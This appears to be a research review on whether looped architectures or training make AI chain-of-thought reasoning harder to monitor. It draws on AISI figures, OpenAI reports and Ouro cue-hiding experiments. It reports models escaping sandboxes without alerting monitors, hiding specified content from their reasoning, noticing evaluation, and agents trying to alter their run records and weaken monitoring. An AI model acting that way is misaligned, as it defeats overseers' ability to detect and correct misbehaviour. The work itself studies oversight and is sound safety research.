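Outside researchers have concentrated on Astra's ability to reason without a chain of thought. Nanda (2026), in *Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought*, gave a range of models 19 reasoning tasks and combined the results into an index. He generated most of the tasks artificially, so the models could not have memorised the answers. A model that scores ten points higher on the index has twice the odds of solving a problem.

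Astra came first, about 31 points ahead of the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. That lead means Astra's odds of solving a given problem were about 8.6 times as high. If Fable 5.1 had a 20% chance, Astra would have about a 68% chance. Nanda thinks this gain is larger than Astra's general improvement would predict, though he adds that other recent models had begun to move in the same direction.

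Subramani tested something closer to the chains of dependent steps discussed in the previous section. For *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, he used questions in which a model must find one fact before it can look for the next. One such question might ask for the birthplace of the architect of the tallest building in a certain city. Without a CoT, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. His main examples are all questions that Sol does badly on, so they make the difference look especially large. Astra did well on some of them, moderately on others and badly on the rest.

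No-CoT capability can also be expressed as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because the existing tasks are too short to test Astra properly. One reader objected that even the upper end in effect assumes Astra would fail every task longer than two hours, which may be too pessimistic.

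AISI measured 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, in results that OpenAI includes in the system card. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate its figure. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the whole jump, given Nanda's results on mostly artificial tasks.

Citing an earlier study by Gould and colleagues, Watts and Sokol (2026) write in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* that capability without a CoT had for years grown about half as fast as capability with one, until Astra broke the pattern.

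A rough estimate of the size of the break assumes that both time horizons grow exponentially and that the one without a CoT doubles half as often. In AISI's figures, the horizon without a CoT is 8.6 times as long for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, or just over three doublings. If the old pattern had held, the horizon with a CoT would have had to double more than six times, growing about 74-fold from one model to the next. This is only an illustration, because the trend and AISI's figures come from different sets of tasks, but a break of that size would be hard to explain by measurement error alone.

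### Whether the break points to the architecture

If the architecture explanation is right, no-CoT capability should rise suddenly when a developer adds depth. Even the two- or threefold increase in depth that Sheffield and colleagues think possible could have had a large effect, because doubling a model's depth may more than double its time horizon. The time a student spends on a problem includes reading, false starts and arithmetic, so a problem that takes nine times as long may not require nine times as many dependent steps. We therefore can't tell from the size of the jump whether modest looping was enough to cause it.

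If OpenAI sharply increased its pretraining effort for GPT-6 Astra, no-CoT capability could have risen just as abruptly without any loops, since a better base model also has less need to write out its reasoning. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to years of research and major investment in pretraining, RL and alignment.

Nanda's finding that Astra's no-CoT gain exceeds its general improvement doesn't settle whether the cause is a new architecture or better pretraining. Better pretraining should also help a model that writes out its reasoning, which seems to favor a new architecture. But earlier reasoning models owed much of their progress to longer CoTs, which raise general capability while doing little for what a model can do without a CoT. If OpenAI put relatively more effort into pretraining this time, no-CoT capability would catch up even with an ordinary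 architecture. Tests of general capability may also understate Astra's progress. OpenAI reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and a perfect score on ExploitBench, and scores so close to the maximum cannot show how much better the model has become.

Training on model-generated data could have a similar effect. Watts and Sokol suggest that very large models trained on answers that originally took written reasoning to produce may learn to reach such answers without writing out the reasoning. This would not require a change in the model's depth.

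The kinds of task on which Astra improved would be more informative than the size of the jump. Extra depth should help most when each step depends on the one before it, and least when the model only has to recall a fact. The same reader who objected to the time-horizon estimate noticed that Astra's results in Nanda's tests were unusually uneven, and very strong on some types of task. If those tasks turn out to have the longest chains of dependent steps, the case for added depth would be stronger but still not conclusive, because better training can have the same effect.

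The break is therefore evidence that Astra did not simply continue the gradual progress of earlier models. This gives the architecture explanation some support, but does not clearly favor it over a large step in pretraining.

### What later models could add

OpenAI warns that if future generations show similar falls, it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many forms of misbehaviour. It is investigating whether it can undo the rise in controllability in future training runs. It has also said that it will not accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit", which it did not specify, unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations.

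A successor would give the best evidence about why reasoning became harder to monitor if OpenAI changed only Astra's architecture or only its training. If controllability fell while the loops stayed in place, developers would have good reason to look for a remedy in training. If OpenAI removed the loops, kept the training the same and got an equally capable model that was easier to monitor, the result would strongly support the architecture explanation. A successor that differed from Astra in every respect could extend the trend but would provide little evidence about its cause.

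Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in too many respects for a comparison of the two to isolate the effect of any one difference. Besides the investment in pretraining and RL and the reported design change, OpenAI says it altered the mix of pretraining data, the grading during RL and the training against attempts to bypass safeguards.

There may be no correct way to divide the fall in monitorability among these changes. Suppose that looping lets a model solve a task without writing out its reasoning, and that RL then trains it to stop writing whatever it doesn't need. The model would still have to write if it had no loops, and it would still write text it didn't need if it hadn't had that training. Removing either change would restore most of the lost text, so nearly all of the fall could fairly be attributed to each. But if better pretraining had already made the text unnecessary, removing the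 loops would restore almost nothing. Astra would look the same next to GPT-5.6 Sol in both cases, so OpenAI cannot use the comparison to determine whether giving up the loops would be worthwhile.

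## Monitorability compared across many models

The capability explanation predicts that models from developers who don't use loops will also become harder to monitor, while the architecture explanation does not. Researchers who compare many models can't hold everything else equal, but they can find out how widespread the decline is.

### The UK AI Security Institute's measurements

AISI tests models from several developers before release. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues expected the foundations of AI oversight to erode without effective intervention. Their assessment drew partly on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, non-governmental organisations and universities. AISI has since tracked the properties that monitoring depends on. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported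 that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

The results cover OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a model that AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT. The table shows the main changes, as 凤凰网科技 reported them.

| What AISI measured | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of mathematics problems solved without written working, in student time | About 6 minutes at most | About 40 minutes (Astra) |
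| Attempted sandbox escapes that succeeded without an alert | Under 15% | 45% (Mythos 5.2), 32% (DERWENT) |
| Leaving specified content out of the CoT on request | Less successful | More successful, though hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words |

The figure for Astra in OpenAI's system card was 30.9 minutes, so AISI's December estimate is almost a third higher. Both figures estimate how long the problems would take a strong student, and both are evidently rough. But the difference between them is small compared with the gap between Astra and the earlier models.

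AISI tested controllability only by explicitly telling models what to leave out. It has no figures for how often models leave such things out in ordinary use.

The models tried to escape simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a model can reach and do. A monitor checked their actions but did not read their reasoning. The rise from under 15% to 45% therefore suggests that Mythos 5.2 is better at acting without looking suspicious. It doesn't show that the model's CoT has become less informative. A monitor that read the CoT might have caught many of those escapes.

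The 45% also excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. It escaped unnoticed in 45% of the remaining runs, or about 16% of all runs. An earlier model that never refused and escaped unnoticed 15% of the time would have nearly the same overall rate. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring how well a monitor detects escapes by a model that does try. But if Mythos 5.2 tends to refuse the most blatant escapes, its remaining attempts will be the hardest to spot, and the comparison will exaggerate its skill.

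The figure also comes from conditions that made escape easier, with the most weakly protected sandbox and a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 whose safeguards were switched off. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex operations. AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

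Some models also seem to notice when they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, and Argon wrote in its CoT that the evaluator was reading it. An overseer would want to see such remarks, but they make the results harder to interpret. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra wrote less after the testers mentioned a monitor. If a model suspects in nearly every run that it is being tested, testers will struggle to find out what it writes when it doesn't.

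The developers' own reports agree with AISI's. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions. OpenAI reported that agents running on Astra had tried to alter the records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal workloads. Their reasoning was transparent in those cases, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. A model can therefore be less monitorable on average and still reveal serious misbehaviour in its reasoning.

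### Models that nobody has reported to loop

Argon matters most here because the reports of looping were about OpenAI. If Argon has no loops and is no deeper than earlier Gemini models, it became harder to monitor without the change that critics blame in Astra, which would support the capability or training explanation. However, the lack of reports of loops in Argon is weak evidence that it has none, since OpenAI's system card did not mention Astra's loops either.

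Google could clear up much of this by publishing the opaque serial depth of Argon and its predecessor, which would show whether the fall in monitorability came with added depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind have already calculated this measure for the Gemma 3 models.

AISI's mathematics results fit the architecture explanation better. The jump from about 6 minutes to about 40 came with Astra, the model reported to loop. The natural next step is to test Argon and Mythos 5.2 on the same problems. If either reached a similar level with an ordinary design, loops could not be necessary for that performance. If both stayed near 6 minutes while matching Astra on tasks that allow written reasoning, the evidence that loops caused the jump would be much stronger.

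Looping explains the other two trends less well. Controllability has risen in recent models generally, and OpenAI is confident that architecture did not cause the rise in Astra. Undetected sandbox escapes were most common with Mythos 5.2, a model from another company, and hidden reasoning alone would not make a model's actions look innocent. If one design change had caused everything AISI found, we might expect the same model to stand out each time.

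But neither of these trends directly measures how much a monitor can learn from the CoT. The main evidence outside OpenAI that monitors can now learn less from it is Google's statement about Argon. The broader trend shows that looping cannot be the only reason AI systems are becoming harder to oversee, but it is much weaker evidence about how much looping contributed to the fall in Astra's CoT monitorability.

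### Reasoning effort and reinforcement learning in OpenAI's 2025 tests

Monitorability looked better a year before AISI's report. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI compared a range of models on 13 evaluations in 24 environments and scored them with g-mean². The tasks include answering health questions, sabotaging a code repository and solving physics problems. The monitor was GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort unless otherwise stated.

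Some of the tests, such as the mathematics problems, involve no misbehaviour. Guan and colleagues found some support for using these neutral tests as a guide to how well a monitor would detect misbehaviour, at least for the models of the time.

If any model in a comparison showed the target behaviour too rarely in a test, the researchers dropped that test for all the models. This makes each comparison fair, but averages from different comparisons may cover different tests. Readers therefore can't establish a trend by comparing average scores from different charts or publications.

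Raising a model's reasoning effort generally made its CoT longer and easier to monitor. This is close to a controlled experiment, because the model's weights, design and training stay the same. Models also usually perform better when they reason for longer, so performance and monitorability rise together in this comparison. The capability explanation therefore has to be about what a model can do without writing, rather than about its performance in general.

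Monitors that read only the CoT did considerably better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. Guan and colleagues described monitorability as quite high at medium and high effort, and saw no particular reason to worry about the trends so far. They were much less confident about short CoTs, where monitorability was generally low.

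Astra, which writes shorter CoTs, later moved towards that weaker range. The reassuring findings of 2025 depended on how much models wrote at each setting, and that amount changed within a year.

Guan and colleagues also found that RL did not materially reduce monitorability, even at the largest scale OpenAI was then using. This counts against the simplest training explanation, that any RL that rewards only results degrades the CoT. Other kinds of training, such as a penalty on length, could still reduce monitorability. The finding also may not hold for later models, since controllability rose during Astra's RL.

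On tests that don't require tools, OpenAI's models tended to have more monitorable CoTs than other companies' models when each ran at the highest effort its developer offered. But the highest setting may mean something different at each company, and the monitor was itself an OpenAI model. In any case, the ranking gave no basis for predicting the monitorability of Astra, the next-generation model OpenAI released nine months later.

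### A smaller model that reasons for longer

Guan and colleagues also studied how monitorability changes with the amount of computing used in pretraining. Their monitorability tax comes from this work. It is the extra computing a developer uses to get a more monitorable CoT by replacing a large model at low effort with a smaller one that gets about the same results at higher effort.

The trade works because the smaller model computes less in each pass through its layers, so it writes down more intermediate results that the monitor can read.

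That extra text is also what raises the cost. As a rough rule, an ordinary transformer does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes. The cost of the smaller model relative to the larger one is therefore approximately

cost ratio ≈ (N_small × T_small) / (N_large × T_large)

where N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens written. Suppose the large model has 200 billion parameters and solves a task with 1,000 tokens of reasoning, while a model with 50 billion parameters needs 8,000. Each token from the smaller model costs a quarter as much, but it writes eight times as many, so the task costs twice as much. At 4,000 tokens the costs would be equal. These figures are only an illustration, but Guan and colleagues did find that the smaller model needed more computing overall. Users may also have to wait longer, because a model writes its tokens one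 after another.

This matters for the capability explanation because both models solve the same tasks about equally well, yet one is easier to monitor. A developer therefore has some choice about monitorability at any level of performance both can reach, though the more monitorable option requires more computing.

That choice isn't available for the hardest tasks, where a company's best model may already need its highest effort and no smaller model can match it by writing more. Using a smaller model that writes more is useful for the large amount of ordinary work that doesn't need the best model, but it offers little for tasks that only the newest model can do, where an undetected failure might also be most serious.

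The trade doesn't show whether size or depth is responsible, because developers usually add layers when they make a model larger, as in the Gemma 3 family. The larger model may need fewer words because it has more knowledge and skill, or because it can take more dependent steps between one word and the next. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with a large model that is no deeper than the small one, which is feasible with a mixture-of-experts design.

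Developers have since replaced the models in this study, in OpenAI's case several times. The direction of the trade-off probably still holds because it follows from how transformers work, but its size may have changed. Astra's monitorability recovered in some tests when it wrote more but not in others, so developers of newer models might gain less monitorability from the extra compute that a longer CoT requires.

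### Capability and monitorability across models

Before reasoning models existed, researchers already suspected that more capable models would write less informative reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a 2023 paper by Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic, tested this by cutting a model's written reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it, then checking whether the final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on the text. On most of the tasks studied, larger models relied on it less.

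Those models had not learned to reason through RL, and many of the questions were easy enough to answer directly. Developers have since trained models to write much longer CoTs and given them tasks they can't do without one. Researchers have also largely moved from measuring faithfulness to measuring monitorability. Even so, the early result and the tradeoff Guan and colleagues found both arise because a larger model can do more without writing out its reasoning.

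MonitorBench (2026), a more recent benchmark, gave a similar result, with capability and monitorability negatively correlated across the models tested. Some of its tasks also appear in experiments on looped models.

The relationship between capability and monitorability is much less regular within one model family. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines small open models during RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program or a fixed rule can check the model's answers. Monitorability did not consistently rise with task scores, as it should have if better reasoners simply explained themselves better. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the correlation was positive for mathematics but often negative in other subjects. In Qwen3-4B, it was negative for mathematics and more strongly positive for code.

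Training the DeepSeek model on instruction-following made it highly monitorable but considerably worse at its tasks. The model's layers stayed the same, so added depth can't explain the change, and neither can greater capability. In this case the training data changed monitorability directly.

This is good evidence that training can matter independently of capability, but poor evidence that capability doesn't matter in frontier models. The two models have about 1.5 and 4 billion parameters and can do little without writing out their reasoning. The capability explanation applies to models that no longer need to write it out, so it predicts little effect in models this small. A weak correlation among small models is compatible with a strong one at Astra's level.

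### What a correlation between models cannot settle

When researchers pool models from several developers, they can find a correlation that doesn't hold among any single developer's models. Suppose two companies have released three models each, with the following scores.

| Model | Capability | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, first | 40 | 0.85 |
| Company A, second | 50 | 0.86 |
| Company A, third | 60 | 0.87 |
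| Company B, first | 70 | 0.65 |
| Company B, second | 80 | 0.66 |
| Company B, third | 90 | 0.67 |

Within each company, monitorability rises slightly with capability, but across all six models the correlation between the two is −0.84. This is because company B's models are more capable and also harder to monitor for another reason, perhaps looping, a penalty on long CoTs or a terse style. A researcher who saw only the six pairs of scores would probably conclude that greater capability makes models harder to monitor.

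Real comparisons carry this risk because a developer's choices are linked. A company with a larger computing budget can train bigger models and also run more RL on them. It may also use more model-generated data and have changed the design to keep costs down. Its models then share many of these choices, so ten models from three companies are closer to three independent observations than to ten. Statistical adjustment can't do much with so few observations, especially when only the companies know the values of the variables to adjust for.

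Guan and colleagues also mention CoTs with odd grammar or strange tokens. They argue that their tests account for these, since the score should drop if the oddities hide something the monitor needs. This is enough to measure monitorability, but a low score doesn't show whether the model left the information out or wrote it in a way the monitor couldn't follow.

A better monitor can help distinguish the two. Guan and colleagues found that a weak monitor was better at monitoring a strong model when the monitor used more compute, and that the extra compute helped more when the monitor could read the CoT. If a stronger monitor finds information that a weaker one missed, that information was in the text, but if no monitor can find it, the model probably didn't write it. These cases call for different remedies, because a developer can upgrade a monitor without retraining the model.

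The same result makes trends over time harder to interpret. If researchers keep one monitor for several years, newer models may seem less monitorable partly because they have become more capable relative to the monitor. If researchers upgrade the monitor with each generation, they may miss a real loss of information in the CoT. Testing every model with both an old and a new monitor would show how much of a trend comes from the monitor and how much from the models.

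Developers can avoid many of these problems by changing one thing at a time in their own models. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers took this approach, but they measured only proxies for monitorability. Outsiders have only the finished models and whatever developers disclose about them.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish five kinds of information, one of which covers the relevant specifications of the base architecture and whether outsiders can access the CoT. Each kind has already been disclosed by at least one leading developer, so the proposal is feasible. But most of what developers now publish comes from their own evaluations, which makes companies hard to compare. The paper therefore recommends that evaluators working inside the companies, or an independent verification organisation, conduct an audit across developers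 with deeper access than public disclosures allow. Such an audit could compare looped models with ordinary ones that have similar task scores and CoTs of similar length, which no outsider can do now.

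## Experiments that change the depth of looped models

Nobody outside OpenAI can change the number of loops in Astra, but researchers can in a few open models. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind and a second one that compared a looped model with ordinary ones.

### The Ouro models and the planted cue

ByteDance's Ouro models come in sizes of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. They match ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks after training on 7.7 trillion tokens, according to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). Wang and colleagues ran the reasoning versions with the default four loops and then with six and eight. Going from four loops to eight raises the effective depth of the smaller model, which has 24 layers, from 96 to 192, and that of the larger one from 192 to 384.

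The researchers knew of no other open model family that reasons well and lets users change the number of loops. They tried Huginn-0125, a looped base model with 3.5 billion parameters, but it rarely used the hints they planted and did not follow instructions reliably enough for testing.

The questions came from eight tasks in MonitorBench. In five of them (Logic, Science, Engineering, Health, and Safety), the prompt includes the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three (Law Judgment, Knowledge, and Preference), the prompt includes information that should affect the answer. For example, one legal question depends on whether a claimant had completed an internal appeals process, and the user adds evidence that the claimant had. Both kinds of addition are called cues here. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, acted as the monitor and judged whether the CoT mentioned the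 cue and relied on it.

Wang and colleagues ran the questions with the cue alone and then with two differently worded instructions not to reveal it. They call the runs with these instructions stress tests.

The score is the true positive half of Guan and colleagues' intervention test, so it depends on how much the cue helped:

effect ratio = (share correct with cue − share correct without cue) / share correct with cue

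score = share of correct answers flagged / effect ratio, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time with the cue and 40% without it. The effect ratio is (0.8 − 0.4)/0.8 = 0.5, so the cue accounts for at least half of the correct answers given with it. If the monitor flags 30% of all the correct answers given with the cue, the score is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

The score doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score. This matters less when the same monitor reads the same model at different depths, because a monitor that flags too much should do so at every depth.

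Wang and colleagues ran each question only four times per condition, so chance could easily make a useless cue look helpful. If a model gets a question right half the time with or without the cue, it will do better with the cue in about 36% of such tests. To make the comparison fair, they kept only questions on which the cue helped at all three depths. A question with a useless cue would pass all three tests only about 5% of the time.

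### Three tasks with lower scores

Under one of the two instructions, which told the models not to reveal the cue, they revealed it less often at eight loops than at four on Logic, Science and Engineering. These scores are for a monitor that reads only the CoT.

| Task | Model | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Ouro 1.4B | 77.9% | 65.2% | 41.8% |
| Logic | Ouro 2.6B | 73.6% | 79.3% | 57.9% |
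| Science | Ouro 1.4B | 40.8% | 33.3% | 23.6% |
| Science | Ouro 2.6B | 52.2% | 55.9% | 43.8% |
| Engineering | Ouro 1.4B | 54.4% | 47.6% | 43.6% |
| Engineering | Ouro 2.6B | 47.1% | 50.8% | 43.1% |

All 12 comparisons between four and eight loops on these tasks showed a fall, across both models and both instructions.

The largest fall, on Logic, comes from a small number of runs. The 1.4B model solved only 8.5% of the original Logic puzzles at four loops, so nearly all its correct answers depended on the cue, and the score is close to the percentage of answers flagged. The published percentages are consistent with 53 of 68 answers being flagged at four loops and 28 of 67 at eight. Repeated runs of one question are not independent, but even if the four runs of each question counted as a single observation, the fall would be more than twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due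 to chance.

The larger model's scores, by contrast, rose slightly at six loops on all three tasks and fell only at eight, twice its default depth. If each added loop moved some reasoning out of the text, the scores should already have fallen at six. The smaller model's scores did decline steadily, so together the two models only partly support a regular relationship between depth and monitorability.

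Wang and colleagues describe the other five tasks as relatively stable. Scores on Law Judgment, Knowledge and Preference stayed at about 88% or higher at every depth. In these tasks the model is asked to take the added information into account, so it may have had little reason to hide the cue. The Safety score under the instruction in the table was already so low, at 10% for the smaller model, that it could hardly fall further. Health was not stable in the smaller model. Its score rose from 39.4% to 59.3%, and any explanation of the falls on Logic also has to allow for this rise.

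Without any instruction to hide the cue, the average over all eight tasks changed little, falling from 72.2% to 71.9% in the larger model and from 71.0% to 68.8% in the smaller one. Science was an exception, with a fall of 16 or 17 points in both models, so on that task, at least, the loss does not depend on telling the model to hide the cue.

A monitor given the answer as well as the CoT had a smaller drop in score. For the smaller model on Logic, its score fell from 77.9% to 59.7%, about half the drop for the monitor given only the CoT.

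### Why the scores fell

Greater capability doesn't seem to explain the change in monitorability. Without cues, the larger model's accuracy rose from 34.7% at four loops to 36.7% at eight, and the smaller model's rose from 27.0% to 28.1%. Average performance with cues also barely changed. Across 32 combinations of task, model and instruction, Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between changes in accuracy and changes in monitorability (−0.126, p = 0.49).

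They also checked whether monitorability fell because the models were writing less. The larger model's average output was about 3,500 tokens at both depths, and the smaller model's grew from 3,745 to 4,177. The correlation between changes in length and changes in monitorability was 0.248 (p = 0.17). With only 32 related data points, the test could miss a moderate effect, and the larger model's output on Logic shrank by 16%. But the smaller model had the biggest fall in monitorability on that task, and its output got slightly longer.

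This differs from Astra, whose lower monitorability came mostly from shorter CoTs. Whatever happened to Ouro at eight loops, it was not mainly that.

The CoTs suggest that the models treated the cue differently at different loop counts. In one Logic puzzle, the task was to work out which of five students wrote which chapter of a book. At four loops, the model's CoT referred to the user's guess 22 times and discussed how to reach that answer without relying on it. At six loops, the model used the guess to check its work. At eight, it reached the same answer without mentioning the guess. Wang and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the pattern, so it can't show how common each kind of response was.

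A fall at constant task scores favours the architecture explanation, according to the table of predictions in the theory section. However, the mechanism behind that explanation does not fit these tests very well. Extra depth is supposed to let a model finish long chains of reasoning without writing them down, but copying an answer already in the prompt takes hardly any reasoning. Ouro could have done that silently at four loops. It mentioned the cue anyway, out of habit rather than need (a distinction drawn by Korbak and colleagues), and at eight loops it did so less often on some tasks.

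Extra depth could still have helped indirectly. A model told not to reveal the cue has to keep the target answer in mind while writing reasoning that appears to reach it independently, and more computation per token may make this easier. The stress tests would then be measuring something closer to CoT controllability. That would not explain the fall on Science when the model was given no such instruction.

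Eight loops may also simply disrupt a model that learned to work with four. The smaller model shows some signs of this. When asked to explain its choice, it increasingly gave only a letter as its final answer, even though its CoT still discussed the cue. On Preference, the score for a monitor that saw only the answers fell from 46.2% to 2.6%. The larger model did not show this drop on that task. Other evidence suggests that Ouro works reasonably well with extra loops. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) cites earlier work which found that Ouro's final outputs become safer as the number of loops grows, even beyond the depth it was trained for. But the paper also cites evidence that extra loops can overwrite predictions that were already correct.

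### A looped model next to ordinary ones

Changing the number of loops in Ouro shows how an already trained model responds. But developers of looped models choose the number before training, so Wang and colleagues also tested Nanbeige4.2-3B, which always runs its 22 layers twice. They compared it with six ordinary models: two with a similar number of parameters, two with a similar number of physical layers and two with a similar effective depth.

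Nanbeige had the highest average score over the eight tasks in two of the three conditions and came a close second in the other. With the cue alone, it scored 81.4%, while the ordinary models scored between 66.1% and 76.9%. Under one instruction not to reveal the cue, it scored 78.8%, compared with 66.2% to 79.3% for the ordinary models. Under the other instruction, it scored 95.2%, compared with 79.1% to 93.5%.

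Those last scores are oddly high, since Nanbeige and the six ordinary models revealed the cue more often when told not to than when told nothing. An instruction not to mention something may prompt a model to discuss it. GPT-5.2 similarly kept using the word "XOR" after testers had forbidden it. Models with better control over their CoTs may respond very differently.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in their training data, their training after pretraining and their general ability, so the matching could only be rough. Gemma-4-E4B, one of the models matched by parameters, has 42 layers and no loops. Nanbeige's effective depth is 44 layers, so comparing the two can show little about added depth. The two models matched by physical layers offer a clearer contrast, since each has 24 layers and no loops. Nanbeige scored about 14 points higher than either with the cue alone,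 but this does not establish that depth helps, because any of the other differences could have produced the gap.

### How the two results fit together

More loops made Ouro harder to monitor on some tasks. This is consistent with Nanbeige's good results, because some of the comparisons with Nanbeige hold effective depth roughly equal, and the architecture explanation predicts no difference in those cases.

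The effect in Ouro was also too small for the second experiment to detect reliably. With instructions not to reveal the cue, Ouro's average over the eight tasks fell by about 5 or 6 points between four and eight loops. The six ordinary models differed by 13 or 14 points in the same conditions, for reasons unrelated to looping. If using two loops had lowered Nanbeige's score by 5 points, it would still have scored above most of the ordinary models. Wang and colleagues found no evidence of a systematic disadvantage for looped models, but their comparison could easily have missed one the size of Ouro's drop.

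A theoretical paper, *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), suggests another reason why the two results differ. It describes a looped transformer that can carry out L consecutive reasoning steps internally and write one token to summarise them. With L = 4, a monitor would have only 25 tokens to read from a chain of 100 steps. But ordinary pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the tokens in the text and gives it no direct guidance on the hidden steps between them, so a looped model may never learn to use much of this capacity for internal reasoning.

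On this account, loops make hidden reasoning possible, and training determines how much of it happens. Nanbeige could therefore have loops and still write out its reasoning like an ordinary model, because it learned from similar text. This is only mildly reassuring, because a developer could train a looped model to do more of its reasoning internally. The paper raises the possibility of treating the number of loops as a budget for latent reasoning and supervising only selected states, so the model need not write out every step.

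### Training looped models to reason internally

Researchers have already started to train the internal steps directly. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopRPT*, give Ouro rewards for what it achieves in each loop. They start with competition mathematics problems and select the tokens that are hardest to predict. A slowly updated copy of the model serves as a teacher. For each loop k, the reward is

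reward(k) = accuracy gain over the teacher − λ × (k − loop at which the teacher would stop)

where the accuracy gain is the difference in the log-probability of the correct token. The factor λ sets the price of an extra loop and is lower for difficult tokens, so the model can afford to spend more time on them. Training also teaches the model when to stop looping.

On the hardest group of tokens, the 2.6B model's average number of loops fell from 3.51 to 2.28, while its accuracy rose from 34.4% to 37.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 81.8% to 85.4%.

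This reduces the depth from about 168 layers per token to 109. Tang and colleagues achieved the reduction by packing the same reasoning into fewer loops. In the formula for the minimum amount of text, D becomes smaller, but so does the number of layers needed for each step. A developer who used this method to make a model a third shallower without losing capability may therefore find that the model needs to write no more than before. Tang and colleagues do not report any measurement of CoT monitorability, so the effect on a monitor is unknown.

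In a September 2026 post, Nick Kuhn, Alek Westover and a third researcher found deep recurrent models to be less robustly CoT-monitorable than normal ones in one setting. This result shows that such a gap can occur, but not how common it is, so it is compatible with finding no gap between Nanbeige and ordinary models. Wang and colleagues group this work with that of Tang and colleagues as early studies of looped models through post-training.

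These experiments don't combine loops with extensive reinforcement learning (RL), the combination that matters most for Astra. *Recurrent Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that RL with verifiable rewards had brought Ouro only limited gains over supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the usual methods rewarding the written output, while much of a looped model's reasoning happens between tokens. If loops let a model leave steps out and RL teaches it to do so, a model that has learned little from RL would show only part of the effect. Newer methods that spread the reward across all the loops might produce a better test case, but they might also encourage the hidden reasoning that worries critics.

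### Whether the internal states become easier to read

Loops might be less of a concern if the model became better at putting its internal states into words. *Loop as a Bridge* (Chen, Liu and Shao, 2026) tested this on Ouro with one to eight loops. The models judged whether answers were safe and whether mathematical solutions were correct, and probes trained on their activations made the same judgements. Probes often do better than the model's stated verdict, which suggests that the activations contain information the model fails to express.

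For the safety test, Chen and colleagues trained the probes on 8,000 safe and 8,000 unsafe answers and tested them on 1,000 of each. For mathematics, they trained them on 8,000 correct and 8,000 incorrect solutions and tested them on 2,000 of each. The models' verbal judgements generally improved with more loops, and the gap between them and the probes narrowed. However, the gap narrowed partly because the probes slowly got worse, as some of the information in the models' activations became harder to extract.

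In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activations during a chosen loop, then asked the model whether it noticed an inserted thought and what it was about. They tested 50 concepts, with 64 trials each. The models identified the concept more accurately only when the researchers inserted it in the final loop. Concepts inserted in earlier loops were much less likely to show up in what the models wrote.

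If ordinary reasoning behaves the same way, even an honest model may be unable to report what happened in its earlier loops. But later loops may erase an inserted pattern only because it is artificial and doesn't fit the rest of the computation. A thought the model produced itself might survive better. Chen and colleagues call their work preliminary and do not treat the results as inherent flaws of looped models, since they studied only one implementation.

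Their experiments also don't measure CoT monitorability. A model that judges answers from other sources more accurately doesn't necessarily reveal more of its own reasoning. The results do suggest that developers can't count on extra loops to make internal monitoring easier as the CoT becomes less informative.

### From Ouro to Astra

Like the earlier small models, Ouro can do little without a CoT, so extra loops can hide less of its reasoning than they could of Astra's. The effect could therefore be larger in a frontier model. It could also be smaller, because some of the effect at eight loops may come from running Ouro with more loops than it was trained for, whereas OpenAI would have trained Astra with the number of loops it uses.

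The range of depths in Wang and colleagues' experiments is also a problem. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an online essay, uses Pachocki's bound on depth to guess that Astra has three or four loops. If so, the smallest number of loops that Wang and colleagues studied is about the number Astra uses. To find out what OpenAI would gain from removing the loops, researchers would have to compare four loops with one or two. Wang and colleagues excluded the two-loop setting because Ouro's responses became too repetitive on some of the harder tasks.

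A developer therefore can't necessarily make a looped model more monitorable by reducing the number of loops after training, because the model may stop working properly. Further training with Tang and colleagues' method can make early loops more useful, but nobody has tested whether a model trained this way and then limited to fewer loops would write out more of its reasoning.

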